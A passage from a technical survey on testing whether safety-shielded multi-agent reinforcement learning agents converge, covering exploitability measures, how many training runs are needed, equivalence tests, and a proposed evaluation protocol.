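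Since the two training methods differed only in their rewards, the penalties caused this failure, not the filter. But the comparison rests on three runs and comes from a paper that proposes a competing method. That method learns only from executed actions and teaches the robots to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision situations. With local sensing, its robots had no collisions in 1,800 test episodes run without the filter.

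### Which games the experiments leave out

The table compares the multi-agent experiments. Unless noted otherwise, the last column compares shielded agents with agents trained without a shield.

| Study | Tasks | Learning algorithm | Runs | Reward with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Four grid maps, 2 agents | CQ-learning | 10 | Centralized: higher on three maps; factored: higher on two |
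| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Two navigation tasks, 4 agents | MADDPG | 10 | Similar on one task, lower on the other |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2022 | Four grid maps, 2 agents | Independent Q-learning | 10 | Mostly similar, sometimes lower with decentralized shields |
| Melcer and colleagues, 2022 | Movement with momentum, 2 agents | Deep Q-networks | 10 or 50 | Similar with full observation, higher with partial observation |
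| Melcer and colleagues, 2025 | One grid map and two Overcooked kitchens, 2 agents | MAPPO | 10 | Higher on the map, slightly lower in Overcooked |
| Xiao and colleagues | Grid maps, 4 agents | CQ-learning | 5 | Higher best reward during training |
| Xiao and colleagues | Two continuous tasks, 4 to 12 agents | DDPG and MADDPG | 5 | At least as high as with collision penalties |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | Robot navigation, up to 3 robots in training | Soft actor-critic and implicit Q-learning | 3 | No training without the filter |

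In nearly all these tasks, the agents share a reward or have separate goals that they can all reach. Adalat and colleagues likewise tested their contract-based shields in six cooperative environments. Agents in such tasks may get in each other's way, but they have little reason to keep reversing their choices as the players in matching pennies do. Steady rewards in these experiments are therefore weak evidence about games where agents' interests conflict.

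The simple adversary task is the only one in the table with opponents. None of the studies tested a shield that blocks all unsafe actions in a two-player zero-sum game, or in any game where unshielded learning is known to cycle. Stag Hunt, which Chatterji and Acar used, is neither kind of game.

The studies also didn't compare centralized shields that differ only in which agent they correct or punish. In the invented game with actions A and B, that choice determined whether the agents settled or cycled.

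## What can an empirical convergence check establish?

An experiment can support a limited claim, for example that two agents behind a given shield settle within a million steps in at least 95 percent of training runs on a given map. It can't show that a shield preserves convergence in general. Return curves, which most studies of shields rely on, are weak evidence even for limited claims, because they can level off while the policies are still changing.

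### What a finite run leaves open

Convergence is a claim about the limit of learning, but every run stops after finitely many updates. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.005, the players spiral away from the equilibrium so slowly that their distance from it grows only from 0.1 to 0.11 in 500 steps. An experimenter who stopped there might conclude that they stay close. Play can also change abruptly late in a run, as when players in Galla and Farmer's random games began using an action they had long neglected.

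A finite run usually can't refute convergence either, since agents that are still cycling when training stops might settle later. The exception is when the learning rules are deterministic and depend only on the current policies. If such agents return exactly to an earlier joint policy, they will repeat the same cycle forever. In other cases, refuting convergence also requires a proof. The calculation for the two-by-two game with actions A and B refutes the claim that every fixed shield preserves convergence. A simulation of that game could only have suggested that the claim was false.

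A convergence claim is easier to test if it specifies a number of steps. For example, if the claim is that the policies stop changing within a million steps, a run of that length shows whether they did so in that run.

Results for one game don't necessarily apply to another. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reanalysed published data from a StarCraft benchmark. Across all 14 maps, the algorithm QMIX performed better and learned faster than another algorithm, VDN. On a subset of six maps, two of each difficulty level, the algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. The choice of maps could also change the conclusion about a shield.

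Researchers can partly avoid this problem by drawing games at random from a defined family, as Zinkevich and colleagues did. The results then estimate how often learning fails in that family, though not in games outside it.

### Why return curves go flat

In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always sum to zero, so a plot of the summed reward is flat whatever they learn. The individual rewards can be uninformative too. Suppose the first player in matching pennies shows heads with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.5. Both have an expected payoff of 0, as they would at the equilibrium. But the second player could win 0.8 per round on average by always showing tails. The first player can't gain by changing strategy, so the total exploitability is 0.8.

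A training schedule can also make a reward curve level off. Many experimenters, including ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, reduce exploration during training. Suppose an agent's preferred action always earns 10 and a random one earns 0 on average. If exploration falls from 50 percent to 5 percent and then stays there, the average reward rises from 5 to 9.5 and levels off, even if the agent learns nothing.

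Shrinking step sizes have a similar effect. If the $n$-th step size in matching pennies is $0.05/n$, the players circle the equilibrium forever, but they complete less than half a turn in the first million steps. In the last 10,000 of those steps, they turn by about a tenth of a degree. The first full turn takes about 25 trillion steps. A plot of their policies or rewards would look as if the players had converged.

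Averaging over runs can hide cycles. Suppose two runs of matching pennies use the same constant step size and start at the same distance from the equilibrium but a quarter turn apart. They stay a quarter turn apart, so whenever the players in one run are at $(x,y)$ relative to the equilibrium, those in the other are at $(y,-x)$. The first player's expected payoffs in the two runs are then $4xy$ and $-4xy$, which average to zero at every step, although neither run settles.

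An average can also combine successful and failed runs into a curve that no run followed. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained single agents on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task for each of two algorithms. About 30 percent of the runs with proximal policy optimization (PPO) failed on a task that required swinging up a pendulum. If, for example, 30 runs earned 0 and 70 earned 100, the mean would be 70, a return that no run achieved. The standard deviation would be about 46, so the usual shaded band would run from 24 to 116 and leave out every failed run.

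A narrow standard-error band does not show that training converges reliably, because the standard error measures uncertainty about the mean and shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows, even if a third of them fail. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting every run and highlighting those at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of performance.

Some evaluation rules also favour unstable learners. The default protocol of Gorsane and colleagues scores the best joint policy found during training, because practitioners usually keep that one. This is reasonable for choosing a policy to deploy in a cooperative task, but it provides little evidence about convergence, since agents that cycle may pass through good policies in every cycle. If play in matching pennies circles the equilibrium at a distance of 0.5, the first player's average payoff is zero, but its highest expected payoff is 0.5 per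 round.

On a benchmark of 26 Atari games, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that scoring the best evaluation during training instead of the final performance changed the results by more than the actual difference between algorithms (*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*).

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a run either settles or fails, by a rule the experimenter fixed in advance, and the true failure rate is $p$. The chance that $n$ independent runs all settle is $(1-p)^n$. If none of them fails, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which this chance would be 5 percent:

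$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs, none of which fails | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of missing a failure rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 73% |
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 29 | 10% | 5% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 299 | 1% | practically 0 |

A single failure weakens the result considerably. If one of ten runs fails, the upper bound rises from 26 to 39 percent.

Oh and colleagues inferred convergence from five runs per task, which could therefore support an upper bound on the failure rate of 45 percent at best. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues did ten runs per map, which could support a bound of 26 percent if every run settled. Pooling their four maps gives 40 runs and a bound of about 7 percent, but only on the average failure rate over those maps, and the rate on any single map could be much higher. The bounds also apply only to the same algorithm, settings and training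 length, because changing the random seed doesn't test a different step size.

Such small numbers of runs are common. Agarwal and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning studies usually used 3 to 10 runs, mostly because each run takes so much computing. Gorsane and colleagues reviewed 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning and found that a third gave no measure of uncertainty.

### No significant difference is not equivalence

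Researchers often compare shielded with unshielded agents and report similar performance, but with few runs they can miss a large difference. For example, all ten unshielded runs might converge while four of ten shielded runs fail to. If the two failure rates were really equal, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 8.7 percent by Fisher's exact test. The difference is therefore not significant at the usual 5 percent level, although the shield may be causing 40 percent of runs to fail.

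Agarwal and colleagues point out that a non-significant result doesn't show that there is no effect. They also compared separate sets of runs of the same algorithm, and the median scores could differ by 20 percent even with 100 runs in each set.

To show equivalence, the experimenter has to state beforehand the margin $\delta$ within which a difference in average return is acceptable. Let $\Delta$ be the true average return with the shield minus the true average return without it. An equivalence test assumes that $|\Delta| \ge \delta$ and rejects this assumption only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for $\Delta$ lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The level is 90 percent because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. If only a loss matters, only the lower end of the interval has to be above $-\delta$.

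The earlier experiments by Melcer and colleagues show how much the two approaches can differ. On the Pentagon map with fixed starts, agents with decentralized shields scored 7.7 points lower on average than unshielded ones, and the shielded average had a standard error of 5.8. Even ignoring the uncertainty in the unshielded average, the 90 percent interval for the difference runs from about −18 to +3. The difference isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a loss of 18 points, so a test with a margin of 5 would not find the two equivalent. With this much variation between runs, a shield that truly caused no loss would need about 80 runs for an 80 percent chance of passing the one-sided test.

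These intervals assume that averages over runs are roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful when there are few runs and some fail badly. Only about 32 percent of Tanaka and Mahmood's results were compatible with a normal distribution under a standard test. Agarwal and colleagues recommend bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed runs instead of assuming a distribution, but found them too narrow with three runs.

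They also recommend the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. It is useful for comparing typical performance but unsuitable for a convergence check, because it can discard the worst quarter of the runs, which may be the ones that failed.

Counting failures avoids some of these problems. The increase in the failure rate due to a shield can't be larger than the failure rate with the shield. So 29 shielded runs without a failure show, with 95 percent confidence, that the shield adds at most 10 percentage points to the failure rate, whatever that rate is without the shield.

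### Have the policies stopped moving?

Experimenters can check convergence more directly than with the return curve by saving the agents' policies at regular intervals and comparing them. For a fixed set of states, they compute how much probability would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. With neural networks, they should compare action probabilities instead of weights, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

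The experimenter has to compare policies over several different intervals, because successive policies can be close together even when learning hasn't converged. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.005, players at a distance of 0.1 from the equilibrium move by only 0.002 per step. After half a turn around the equilibrium, or about 157 steps, they are on the opposite side, more than 0.2 from where they started. After a full turn they are close to where they started, so a comparison over that interval would also show only a small change.

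An experiment with a post-posed shield needs to record proposed and executed actions separately. When there is only one agent, its proposals can drift forever between actions that the shield treats alike, without affecting the agent's behaviour. With a centralized shield, such drift matters because it can change the other agents' best replies, as in the two-by-two game.

Policies that have stopped moving may still be far from an equilibrium. This requires a different measurement.

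### Measuring exploitability exactly

To find out what an agent could gain by deviating, the experimenter freezes the other agents' policies. If these depend only on the current state, the remaining agent faces an ordinary MDP. Standard planning methods then give the value of its best policy, and subtracting the value of its current policy gives the possible gain:

$$g_i(\pi)=\max_{\hat\pi^i}V^i(\hat\pi^i,\pi^{-i})-V^i(\pi^i,\pi^{-i}).$$

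Researchers combine these gains in different ways. The sum over all agents is often called NashConv. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) divides this sum by the number of players and calls the result exploitability, while others take the largest gain. In matching pennies, if one player chooses heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.5, the sum is 0.8, the average 0.4 and the largest gain 0.8. All three are zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium, but their values aren't comparable across studies that use different definitions.

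The measure also has to match what the agents are supposed to converge to. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) recommends exploitability for zero-sum games and NashConv for Nash equilibria in general. To check convergence to a coarse correlated equilibrium, as with V-learning, the experimenter has to test deviations against the correlated mixture of past policies rather than the agents' latest policies.

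To test whether agents have reached an equilibrium of the shielded game, an experimenter must keep the shield on while testing deviations and include any punishments in the payoffs. In the two-by-two game, for example, BA is an equilibrium without a shield but not with the shield that replaces AA with AB. If training stopped at BA and the experimenter removed this shield before testing deviations, they would measure an exploitability of 0 instead of 1 and wrongly conclude that the agents had reached an equilibrium of the game they were trained on.

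Exact calculations are feasible for small games and some larger ones. On a grid map with 100 free cells, two agents have at most 10,000 combinations of positions. If each agent has five actions, computing a best response requires a table of 50,000 entries. If the shield has memory, the table grows in proportion to the number of the shield's internal states. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes a library that computes exact exploitability in five larger benchmark games on ordinary hardware, using a representation about 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree.

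### When the best response has to be learned

In large games, the experimenter can train a new agent against the frozen policies instead. The trained agent is one possible deviation, so its true gain can't exceed that of the best deviation. Learned responses therefore give a lower bound on exploitability. A large gain shows that the policies aren't an equilibrium, but a small gain may only mean that the new agent learned badly.

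Timbers and colleagues tested how close this bound comes to the exact value, using a method that combines reinforcement learning with search. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, the method found between 86 and nearly 100 percent of that value. In a large version of poker, it found 98.9 percent against an opponent that played at random but only 69 percent against one that always called.

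The learner also failed to find a winning strategy against a chess agent in the later stages of that agent's training, even though the agent couldn't beat the stronger levels of Stockfish, a standard chess program. The researchers suspect that the learner never won early on and so had nothing to learn from. In Go, it learned to beat an agent that had won every game against two established programs, by exploiting a mistake in how the agent judged finished positions.

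The Go result also illustrates why games against fixed opponents are a poor substitute. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that scores in these games can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' particular flaws.

Several newer studies try to tighten the lower bound. *NashPG* (2025) trains a newly initialized PPO agent against the policies saved at each checkpoint. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) obtains three responses by different methods and uses the most successful. The experimenter should then measure that response's gain in fresh episodes, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high and may no longer be a lower bound.

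*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026), a study of simulated electricity markets, freezes the other agents, switches off their exploration, and retrains one agent. It then compares that agent's old and new policies on the same sequence of electricity demand, which removes some of the chance differences between them. In its single-agent tests, a learner passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for its distance from the known optimum is below a set threshold. The same rule would be misleading for a learned best response, because the interval covers sampling error but not the possibility that a better response exists.

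When learned responses do succeed, the result is hard to dismiss. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two-player tests in which PPO agents trained against frozen policies from three multi-agent methods. The PPO agents won about 90 percent or more of games against each method's policies. The averages cover only three random seeds, but the gap is large.

### Restarts, perturbations and longer training

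Training from different initial policies shows whether the outcome depends on the starting point. In a potential game, separate runs may settle on different equilibria, and the average return across runs then describes none of them. Comparing the final policies of all the runs shows whether this has happened.

A perturbation tests whether an equilibrium is stable, meaning that the agents return to it after a small shift. If both players in matching pennies start with an exactly even mix and use exact gradients, they never move, and their exploitability is zero. By every measure so far, they have converged. But if the experimenter shifts one player's probability by 0.01, then with a step size of 0.05 they are 0.5 away from the equilibrium after about 200 steps.

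Extending training is most informative when the step size and the amount of exploration are fixed, because changing them on a schedule can create a plateau. With sampled rewards, the policies will keep fluctuating even near a stable equilibrium. Repeating the test with a smaller step size usually helps distinguish these fluctuations from a cycle. Noise around a stable equilibrium shrinks with the step size, whereas in matching pennies the players eventually end up at least 0.5 from the equilibrium at any constant step size. The run with the smaller step size must be longer because each cycle takes longer. For algorithms whose guarantee requires shrinking steps, such as Q-learning, this is only a diagnostic and doesn't test the guarantee.

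More training doesn't always bring agents closer to an equilibrium. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that in games with hidden information, continuing to train with standard self-play reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to reduce exploitability. After 100,000 training episodes, one of Timbers and colleagues' Leduc poker agents was slightly more exploitable than an agent that played at random.

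### A test protocol for a shield

The following protocol combines these checks. The thresholds are examples, and an experimenter should adapt them to the task before training starts.

1. State the claim. It should name the games, the shield, the learning algorithm and its settings, the training length and the sense of convergence. It should also give the highest acceptable failure rate and the largest acceptable loss of return.
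2. Define a failed run. For example, a run fails if any two checkpoints from the last fifth of training differ by more than 0.05 in their action probabilities, or if exploitability at any of these checkpoints exceeds 2 percent of the range of possible returns.
3. Try the test on known cases. In the two-by-two game, it should fail the shield that executes AB in place of AA and fines agent 2, and pass the one that executes BA and fines agent 1. If it can't tell them apart, it isn't ready for a game whose answer is unknown.
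4. Choose games in which the agents' interests conflict as well as cooperative ones. Include some where a theorem guarantees convergence without the shield, so that a failure points to the shield or to the way the experiment departs from the theorem's assumptions.
5. Train agents without a shield and with several versions of it that differ only in which agent they correct or punish. All versions should use the same settings and receive the same amount of tuning.
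6. Run enough seeds for the claim. With no failures, 59 runs per game and version support a bound of 5 percent. Runs that crash or produce numerical errors count as failures.
7. Save checkpoints throughout training and compare them over several intervals, for proposed and executed actions separately.
8. Measure exploitability through the shield at several late checkpoints. Use exact best responses if possible. Otherwise, train at least three responses per agent, and check on a small game that the method finds most of the true gain.
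9. Continue some of the runs for ten times as long with a fixed step size, and perturb the policies in others.
10. Report every run, the number of failures with its upper bound, and the interval for the difference in return. Say which exploitability values are exact and which are lower bounds.

The eighth step can require the most computation. With two agents, three learned responses each and 59 runs, a single checkpoint requires 354 additional training runs for each version of the shield. If that is too many, an experimenter can measure a random sample of the 59 runs, but then only the sampled runs count towards the bound on failures. If the sample has ten runs and all of them pass, the bound is again 26 percent.
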